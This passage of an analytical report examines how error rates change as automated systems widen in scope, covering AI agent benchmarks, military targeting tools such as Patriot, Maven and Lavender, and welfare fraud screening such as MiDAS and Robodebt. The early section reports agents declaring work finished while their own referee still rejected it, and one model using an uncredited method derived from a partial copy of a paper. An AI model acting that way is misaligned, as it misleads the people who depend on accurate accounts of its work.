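| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
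| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In 13 months the best success rate rose more than sixteenfold, from 2.5% to 41.3%, while the failure rate per project fell from 97.5% to 58.7%. The rise was this steep partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. If each project had ten independent requirements and the agent had to meet all of them, a success rate of 2.5% would mean that it met each one 69% of the time, and a rate of 41.3% would mean 92% of the time. An agent can therefore get much better at the parts of a job before it completes many whole jobs.

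The rise shows that the error rate at a given scope can fall quickly. It can't show how scope affects the error rate, because the index has no narrower version of each project for comparison. A freelance brief may also leave fewer decisions open than a research question does, since the client has usually decided what to order. An agent that fails to design a building may have misjudged what the client wanted, or it may be bad at three-dimensional drawing. The rise isn't due to the models alone, because the Center for AI Safety ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with stronger scaffolds (the software around the models) than the earlier agents had.

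In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks differ from the freelance projects, so the contrast with 41.3% may reflect harder work, a stricter judge or both.

### Separating openness from difficulty

A paired test of open-ended goals would assign the same project twice, once with only the final goal and once with subgoals chosen by an expert. The same judges would grade both results without knowing which was which. None of the studies above did all of this.

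Epoch came closest when it gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper and set the task again. The model then only had to carry out an existing method, but it still fell short of the paper's score. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO, got several poor results and abandoned it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method that it derived from a partial copy of SDPO and did not credit. Much of the difficulty remained even when the method was already available, so the open goal does not explain the whole gap between the models and the human researchers.

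The logs of Kirgis and colleagues, however, show errors that a supervisor could have prevented. Setting the next subgoal could have kept an agent from settling on a method after five of its planned 42 hours, and refusing the draft could have kept an agent from stopping while its own referee was still rejecting the paper. Nobody has measured how much such errors add to the error rate of agents with open-ended goals. A company that lets an agent decide what counts as finished will also need someone other than the agent to judge the result, because a passing test or a confident write-up is weak evidence that the work is good.

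## Automated targeting in wider conditions

Armed forces automated parts of targeting decades before LLM agents existed. Most of these systems judge each case in a single step, so task length matters less than the range of conditions and the population they judge. Errors are also harder to count than in business or research, because it may never be known whether a man killed in an air strike was a combatant.

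Targeting tasks differ greatly in scope. A missile-defence battery has to recognise a few kinds of incoming weapon. A program that looks for tanks in aerial images has to cope with any landscape, season and camera angle. A system that nominates people or buildings for attack has to assess a large number of them, most of them not lawful targets. A planning tool has to choose aircraft, weapons, routes and timing together. The reported error rates don't rise consistently with scope from missile defence, the narrowest task, to planning, the widest, though they also count different things.

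### Patriot and friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. It had a narrow task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

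The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how Patriot came to classify a British jet as a missile. The computer compared each radar track with stored criteria, including the object's flight profile and whether it answered an identification signal. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that replies to this signal automatically. As a Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March, its flight profile matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. It did not reply to the signal, probably because the equipment had lost power without alerting the crew. A simpler, unencrypted signal was also in use, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The soldiers' screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

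The Royal Air Force's inquiry found the criteria too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the known threat came only from Iraq's. The wider scope probably contributed to an error. Each extra type of missile added to the flight paths that the computer treated as hostile, and the enlarged set included the path of a descending jet. With narrower criteria, however, Patriot might have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

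The inquiry also listed other causes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the soldiers saw little of what was happening elsewhere in the sky. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries. Even with the broad criteria, the mistake would not have happened if the Tornado's identification reply had worked.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army already had some warning of such mistakes, because operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. They learned to react quickly and trust the system. A short delay might have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would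 probably have reclassified it as the aircraft's path changed.

How bad Patriot's record looks depends on the unit.

| Opportunities for error | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
| Flights by coalition aircraft | 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Possible radar observations of friendly aircraft | Millions | At most about one in a million |

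The 18% is a false discovery share, the proportion of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes, and it is so high largely because real missiles were rare. The board counted more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, whereas Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2% of engagements, with no change in Patriot's accuracy.

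The board recommended giving operators more control, but human judgement can also fail. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

### Objects in aerial images

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports on a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson estimated that it was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

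The 90% is the program's confidence in its answers. Simpson gave no figure for its accuracy in the original conditions, so we don't know how far accuracy fell. The test shows that the program's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy in the new conditions. This would undermine a common safeguard, in which people check only the cases where a program is unsure. If the Air Force had reviewed only answers with less than 80% confidence, most of the mistakes could have gone unchecked.

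The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change made performance worse. Simpson blamed the training data, which armed forces can't easily broaden. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but photographing Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle is much harder.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video, had similar trouble in the field. More than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again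 after the Maven team sent someone to help, and during one raid the software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

In test results reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its error rate per object was about 40%, two and a half times the analysts' 16%. Maven could still find more objects in total because it works much faster. For example, if Maven examined 10,000 objects in the time the analysts took to examine 1,000, it would identify 6,000 correctly and make 4,000 errors, while the analysts would identify 840 correctly and make 160 errors.

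The Somali figure was the share of detections that were wrong, while the 60% from the later tests was the share of objects that Maven got right. The two can't be compared to measure progress, because a program that marks almost everything will miss few objects but raise many false alarms.

Maven's training images came mostly from deserts, and its success rate dropped in other landscapes. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the algorithms performed poorly in Ukraine when there was snow or when Russian tanks had lost their turrets. How much the success rate dropped in snow is hard to confirm.

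Developers can partly repair this kind of failure. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, and the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. By May 2022, three months after the Russian invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. It sent 267 on its busiest day. Kraus doesn't report how many of the locations were correct, so the growing output is evidence that officers found Maven useful but doesn't show that it was accurate.

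In both the Air Force test and Maven, the problem seems to have been more that the conditions were unfamiliar than that they were varied. A program trained on both deserts and snow has a wider range than one trained on deserts alone, and would probably make fewer errors in a Ukrainian winter. The error rate rises when users extend a system to conditions its developers didn't prepare it for.

### Lavender and the length of a list

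An image recogniser may only have to decide whether an object is a tank. Deciding whether a person belongs to an armed group is a different kind of judgement, because membership can't be determined from what is visible. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Israeli military's Lavender tool rates people in Gaza by their suspected links with Palestinian armed groups so that the military can label them as targets.

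In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that the army had relied almost completely on the Lavender system during the first weeks of the war in Gaza. Its anonymous sources said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. The 10% apparently comes from a check of a random sample. Ynetnews reports that an intelligence unit concluded from such a check that Lavender was 90% accurate, after which the army approved its extensive use.

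If the 10% error rate holds for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people should not have been on it. At the same rate, a list of 1,000 names would have contained about 100 wrong ones, so the longer list puts 37 times as many people in danger by mistake. Some people on the list may never have been attacked, but the army also marked their homes for possible air strikes, so one wrong name could lead to several deaths.

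The same errors are rare as a share of the whole population. Gaza had roughly two million residents, so 3,700 wrong names would amount to fewer than one resident in 500. The two rates differ because most of the people judged are not militants, which is the same reason they differed in the expense claims example.

The error rate might also have changed as the list grew. Any system that assigns ratings needs a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off is the usual way to lengthen the list. The added names then have weaker evidence against them. For example, if 5% of the first 10,000 names were wrong, an overall rate of 10% would mean that nearly 12% of the other 27,000 were wrong. A single average can't show whether this happened. To find out, the army would have had to check separate samples of people with high and low ratings.

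Sampling error matters less to the figure than how the unit decided which names were wrong. In a sample of 300 names with 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. If the unit's officers checked Lavender's results against the same intelligence that Lavender had used, they would have missed any error in that intelligence. The figure also depends on who counts as a member of an armed group. Officers might disagree, for example, about whether an unarmed relative who occasionally passed on messages was a correct result.

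Human review could have removed many errors before anyone acted on them, but one of +972's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure that the target was male. This check can catch only cases where Lavender had marked a woman. At that pace, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Ten minutes per name would take more than 6,000 hours. A longer list therefore needs many more reviewers or gets a weaker review.

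The Israeli military disputes this account. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It says the tool is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case.

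Both accounts of rules and practice could be accurate, because officers under pressure can ignore a directive. But the accounts directly contradict each other about what the tool does. If it only stores and compares records, it has no error rate of the kind +972 describes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. The figure of 3,700 therefore illustrates how errors add up when a fixed error rate applies to a long list. It is based on contested reports and is not a count of victims.

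### Plans of attack

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to compare AI tools with human planners. The table combines official figures with those in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

| Experiment | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | AI seven times faster | AI made no more mistakes than people |
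| DASH-2 | AI: 10 plans in 8 seconds. People: 3 plans in 16 minutes | About equal |
| DASH-3 | AI: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best AI tool: 97% of plans workable. People: 48% |

In DASH-2, held in July, the task was to choose the best available weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. The companies had only two weeks to build their software.

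Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, was more cautious than the official account. He told reporters that some of the AI plans would not have worked and people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer can easily overlook such a mistake because the weapon would be a good choice on a clear day.

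The general's remarks are compatible with the finding that AI and people were about equally accurate, since people also produce bad plans. But the tools produce far more of them. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, or 90 for each problem. A human team with the same error rate would produce about one bad plan among its three. The commander needs only one good plan, so having more plans helps if someone can tell which are good, but otherwise adds work without making the chosen plan safer.

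DASH-3 widened the task in September. Teams from the US, Canada and the UK had to plan air strikes, relocate aircraft from damaged bases, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. The best tool's plans were workable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans. This is good evidence that a broad planning task need not have a high error rate, but weaker evidence that AI is twice as good at planning as trained officers.

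Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained why in an interview for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately gave the human planners work outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had experience only in air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They also had to work without their usual networks and data, which are classified. The planners and the AI tools received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, and many of the planners forgot or misremembered details.

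The company behind the best tool had also prepared the information by hand, cleaning up every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. A wide task is easier when all the relevant facts are already in one consistent format. In a real war, new information would arrive too quickly for people to prepare all of it this way.

The 97% also comes from the best of several tools, so luck may have raised it. Neither Breaking Defense nor the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives a figure for the other tools. According to Henley, the simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the test may have missed mistakes like the infrared weapon in cloud. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI plans as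 about 80% solutions, a good starting point that needed more work.

Producing these plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If AI tools carried out each step with 97% reliability, and errors were independent, 67% of the final plans would be free of errors. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that the Air Force intends them to support human planners.

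The experiments can't isolate the effect of scope. The task became wider between DASH-2 and DASH-3, and the AI tools did better relative to people, but the scenario, the briefing material and the planners' familiarity with the work may also have changed.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an air strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By September the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. But officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that US forces were responsible.

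These officials give the best available account of the causes. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, says that American intelligence had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

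By this account, the original mistake was an outdated record, which could also have misled a person planning the strike by hand from the same database. But some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. By then Maven had grown from a video-analysis project into a targeting platform, supplied by the software company Palantir. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, these staff relied on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. They had in effect widened Maven's scope by assuming it would do this extra job, without anyone testing whether it could.

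How much Maven contributed is still uncertain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that the system recommended the school site as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a person made the final decision. Both claims could be true, because an officer can approve a recommendation without examining it closely. Kraus quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe responding to Maven's conclusions.

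Erfan's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), goes further than the evidence. The Bloomberg investigation that the article summarizes also lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as causes. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the official findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them in late October, so AI's share of the blame may change.

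The pace of the campaign may have made the error more likely to get through. Manson told Hendrix that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 12,000 by early April. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added LLMs to it and 5,000 afterwards, while people's ability to cross-check the results was declining. The effect of pace is plausible but unproven. One target every 86 seconds would leave a single team no time to look at old satellite photographs, but 50 teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each target. Staff may also have checked many of the targets long before the war began.

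More automation might also have prevented the strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. If this check had identified the building as a school, someone would have had a reason to look again.

### Missing counts

The Minab strike alone doesn't establish Maven's error rate. One known mistake among 1,000 targets on the first day means that at least 0.1% were wrong, but the true share could be much higher. Journalists and the UN investigate a strike on a school, but they may never notice the same kind of error when planners mistake an empty warehouse for a weapons store.

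Even if we found the other mistakes, we would need a comparable campaign without Maven, with the same standard for what counts as a wrong target, to tell whether Maven made mistakes more common. A rise in the number of wrong strikes wouldn't show that Maven raised the error rate, because Maven allows the military to attack more targets. If planners attack five times as many targets and make half as many errors per target, the number of wrong strikes will be two and a half times as high.

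Two examples from Maven's supporters also fail to show how often an AI system would have prevented an error or caused a new one. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another, who had seen US forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. The Patriot shootdowns are reason enough to doubt such a general claim, though the technology has changed a great deal since 2003.

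Some secrecy is understandable, since an enemy who knew when a recogniser fails could exploit those failures. But error counts reveal much less than a description of the system's weaknesses. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, yet its public summary gives the number of missiles engaged, friendly flights and aircraft lost. Similar totals for Maven would show how often its recommendations lead to a strike on the wrong target. If the military also published the number of targets per reviewer, outsiders could begin to test whether errors become more common as target lists grow.

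## Fraud detection in large populations, with and without human review

Welfare agencies leave a much better record of their mistakes than armed forces do. An agency that flags a benefit claim usually investigates it, and auditors, courts or journalists may later review the results. These records show how often a system's flags are wrong when it judges a large population. They also show what can happen when an agency stops a payment or declares a debt before anyone has checked the flag.

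### How the base rate affects the false discovery share

Three numbers determine how many flags are wrong. The base rate, p, is the share of claims that are fraudulent. The detection rate, d, is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of honest claims that it flags. The system's correct flags make up a share dp of all claims, and its wrong flags make up a share f(1 − p). The false discovery share, the proportion of flags that are wrong, is therefore

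f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp).

The table applies this formula to a system that judges 100,000 claims with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False discovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 92% |

As with the expense claims, the false discovery share rises even though the system is no worse at recognising fraud. The number of wrong flags hardly changes, but the amount of fraud falls tenfold with each row. An agency could move from the top row to the bottom row by screening every claim it pays instead of only those its staff already suspect.

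The overall error rate, which counts both missed fraud and false alarms, falls at the same time, from 1.9% of claims in the top row to 1.0% in the bottom row. The agency could truthfully say that its software had become more accurate as it expanded, even though more than nine in ten of the people it now flagged were innocent.

The agency would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000 to bring the false discovery share back to 9% at a base rate of 0.1%. Human review may be more practical. Suppose a reviewer examines every flag, dismisses nine in ten of the wrong ones and keeps nine in ten of the right ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's, about 100 wrong flags and 81 right ones remain, and the false discovery share falls from 92% to 55%. A second, equally accurate reviewer would lower it to 12%.

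Review therefore matters more as a screen widens. Dropping a single reviewer would raise the false discovery share from 1% to 9% for the narrow screen in the top row, and from 55% to 92% for the widest screen.

The formula treats the detection and false-alarm rates as fixed, but a wider population may change them because it can include kinds of claim that the system handles badly. The agency can also change both rates by adjusting the score above which the system flags a claim. A lower base rate is therefore only one possible cause of a rise in the false discovery share.

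### Housing benefit reviews in the UK

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Councils run it, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays them to review claims that may be out of date. DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, describes a model that predicts the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed. The model scores every live claim each month, but only to select claims for review. A council officer then looks at the evidence for the highest-scoring claims and recalculates the award.

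DWP tested the model in 2019 with 16 councils, which reviewed claims the model had rated high-risk or medium-risk. Entitlement changed in 64% of the high-risk cases and 22% of the medium-risk ones. If a flag counts as wrong when the review leaves entitlement unchanged, the false discovery share in the high-risk group was 36%. DWP concluded that the model was a good predictor and funded up to 200,000 reviews nationwide over six months.

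The results were much worse after the expansion. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, uses figures the group obtained from DWP covering three years of use. It reports that only about one in three people reviewed was receiving the wrong amount, so the false discovery share had risen from 36% to about 67%. The group estimates that reviews of correct claims cost £4.4 million. At DWP's rate of £21.43 per review, that would pay for about 205,000 reviews, close to the 200,000 in the title.

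The rise doesn't show that the model became worse at telling claims apart, although Big Brother Watch calls the algorithm underperforming. Councils may have reviewed more claims with lower risk scores. The circular told them to move on to the next highest score if they had reviewed a claim within the past year and saw no value in repeating it, and to consider doing the same if they had fewer high-risk cases than expected. At the pilot's success rates for each risk group, a national programme in which 27% of reviews were high-risk and 73% medium-risk would find a change in one case in three.

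The base rate may also have fallen. Each successful review corrects a claim, so the programme gradually removes the errors it targets. To separate these explanations, DWP would need to review a random sample of claims each year, including ones with low scores, and compare the results by score.

Another DWP exercise suggests that a national check can have a low false discovery share if it targets a group in which errors are common. In 2019, 365 councils agreed to review 72,000 claims by self-employed people who had declared the same earnings for more than a year. Entitlement changed in 75% of the reviews. The selection rule was far simpler than the risk model, but self-employed earnings rarely stay the same for a year, so many of these claims were wrong.

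Some of the changes counted as successes may have been increases in entitlement, since the reviews look for any change. A flag also isn't an accusation of fraud. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that the council doesn't suspect them of hiding anything, but it also warns that the council will suspend their claim if they don't complete the review within a month. A wrong flag can therefore cost an eligible person money if they are ill or miss the letter.

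DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 12/2025* (2025), a bulletin for councils, came out as the initiative was about to enter its seventh year. Test Valley says DWP has asked it to review only claims from people of pension age in 2026/27. This narrows the population, but it will reduce the share of wasted reviews only if pension-age claims are wrong more often than other claims or the model assesses them more accurately.

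DWP is using automation to help choose which recipients of Universal Credit, a much larger benefit, to review. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, DWP expects to review more than two million recipients by the end of the decade. If two thirds of those reviews found nothing wrong, as with housing benefit, more than 1.3 million people would have to produce documents even though their payments were correct. The true share could be quite different because the benefit and the selection method differ.

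### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took unusual care over its screening model, partly because a national algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 Dutch parents. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers had always read each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city hoped a model could flag fewer applications more accurately.

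Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, to calculate a risk score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out characteristics such as nationality and gender. The model had little authority because, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

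Internal tests suggested that the Smart Check model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through it in 2023. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants.

The training data probably explain part of the failure. They came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, who were a poor sample of all applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of data the city shared with journalists, notes that more than half the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the population the model would judge.

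In the published results for Dutch citizens, the first version of the model flagged 26% of the applications that did not deserve an investigation, and 40% of its flags were wrong. These figures imply that 47% of the applications deserved an investigation (the base rate) and that the model flagged 44% of those. If the base rate were 7% and the 26% and 44% rates stayed the same, 89% of the flags would be wrong.

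The real pilot was probably not that bad, since its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' flags had been. Ordinary applicants may have had lower scores than the people in the training data, which would have reduced the false-alarm rate. The 7% is also the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the true share that were faulty. An advisory council that included benefit recipients put fraud at around 3% of applications and called the algorithm disproportionate for that reason.

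Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city had set the cut-off too low. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Raising that number would have reduced the wrong flags, but the model would also have missed more faulty applications. Lighthouse Reports treats this as an easy fix, but a higher cut-off could not have made the model better at telling good applications from bad ones.

The city was more worried about bias. Among applicants whose applications were sound, the first version wrongly flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch citizens. Yet 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch citizens. Both results are possible because the data recorded a higher share of faulty applications among non-Dutch applicants, which can lower the share of flags that are wrong even when the false-alarm rate is higher. The labels in the data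 came from past decisions by city staff, so the higher recorded share of faulty applications may itself reflect bias.

To correct the imbalance, the city changed how much weight each group's cases had in training. The imbalance disappeared in tests, but in the live pilot the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The pilot had only 1,600 applicants, so that difference could be chance. If half were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged.

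The errors in the pilot seem to have come mainly from the city building the model on one population and using it on another. Nothing in the pilot suggests that removing human review or giving the model too much authority caused them. A wider screen can avoid this mismatch if its developers train and test it on a random sample of the people it will screen.

### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

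Michigan gave its system far more authority. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could find a person guilty of unemployment benefit fraud and impose a penalty without any human decision. In other cases, the program flagged suspected fraud and referred it to an investigator.

The state later reviewed both kinds of case. The table uses the totals in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). These totals leave out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through appeals.

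| Who made the original finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If the review was right, these percentages are the shares of the program's fraud findings that were wrong. They don't measure how often the program missed fraud in the much larger number of claims where it found none.

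Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gave a higher, better-known figure of 93% in a headline, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) provides the counts behind it. Of the first 22,427 fraud findings the state reviewed, 20,965 were not fraud. If all 22,427 were among the 40,195 automated cases, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining automated findings. The first batch therefore had a higher error rate than the rest, and 85% is the better estimate for automated findings as a whole.

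If the investigators' involvement explained the entire gap between 85% and 44%, sending every automated case to an investigator would have prevented about 16,500 wrong findings. But the agency did not assign cases at random. It may have sent investigators the cases with the strongest evidence of fraud, in which case fewer of their findings would have been wrong anyway. The staff who reviewed the findings may also have been reluctant to overrule colleagues.

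The boundary between the two groups is also uncertain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. By August, that count had fallen to 22,589, although the overall number of cases had grown. Some cases seem to have changed category, perhaps because staff had done very little in them.

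The agency evidently made many mistakes even when people were involved. The state reversed nearly half of the investigators' findings. For comparison, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, though the two rates aren't equivalent because people choose which decisions to appeal.

A bad rule explains much of this. In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, people had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. The program may have been right about the overpayment and wrong only about the fraud. Pay records show overpayments but not intent, so an honest mistake on a form could look the same as a lie.

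Coarse data caused other errors. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who had to report her part-time earnings every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half. The employer had reported what she actually earned each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name. An investigator who added up the two weeks would have seen that the totals agreed.

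The agency also found cases in which employers had reported wages by the quarter, and people had earned the money in weeks when they weren't claiming benefits. A person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could do everything correctly and still appear to have hidden income.

Government Technology reports that MiDAS judged old cases as well as new ones, going back as far as 2007, and that a September 2014 report by the consultancy CSG described the older cases as more complicated, partly because they used data converted from an earlier system. The older cases widened the range of conditions MiDAS had to handle, but nobody has published separate error rates for old and new cases.

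These errors were much more harmful because MiDAS turned suspicions directly into penalties. A false suspicion does the claimant little harm if an investigator reviews and dismisses it. The agency had to arrange more than $20.8 million in refunds. It stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, and trained staff now make them.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people had declared while receiving benefits with annual totals from the tax office. If a person did not explain a difference, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result. This method assumed that annual income could show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. In 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

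Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13. She correctly declares no income and receives $6,500. Her tax record shows $19,500 for the year, which averages $750 a fortnight. The system applies that average to the fortnights she claimed, which reduces her benefit to $175 a fortnight, and calculates a debt of 13 × $325, or $4,225, although she owes nothing.

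The tax record in this example is accurate, so better data on her annual income would not help. The calculation depends on when she earned the money. Averaging is accurate for someone whose income is the same all year, but people who claim unemployment benefits often work irregularly, so the rule was least reliable for the people the government applied it to.

Officials had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, but they also investigated discrepancies themselves and could require an employer to supply payslips when the claimant had none. Robodebt largely removed this step and left claimants to find the evidence, sometimes from jobs they had held years earlier. People who had moved house might never see the letter asking for it, and those who didn't reply could be given a debt calculated by averaging.

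Dropping the manual work allowed the scheme to go from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. At that pace, it would have produced about 52 times as many wrong debts even if the share of wrong debts had stayed the same. That share very probably rose too, because fewer officials were looking for payslips that would have corrected the calculation.

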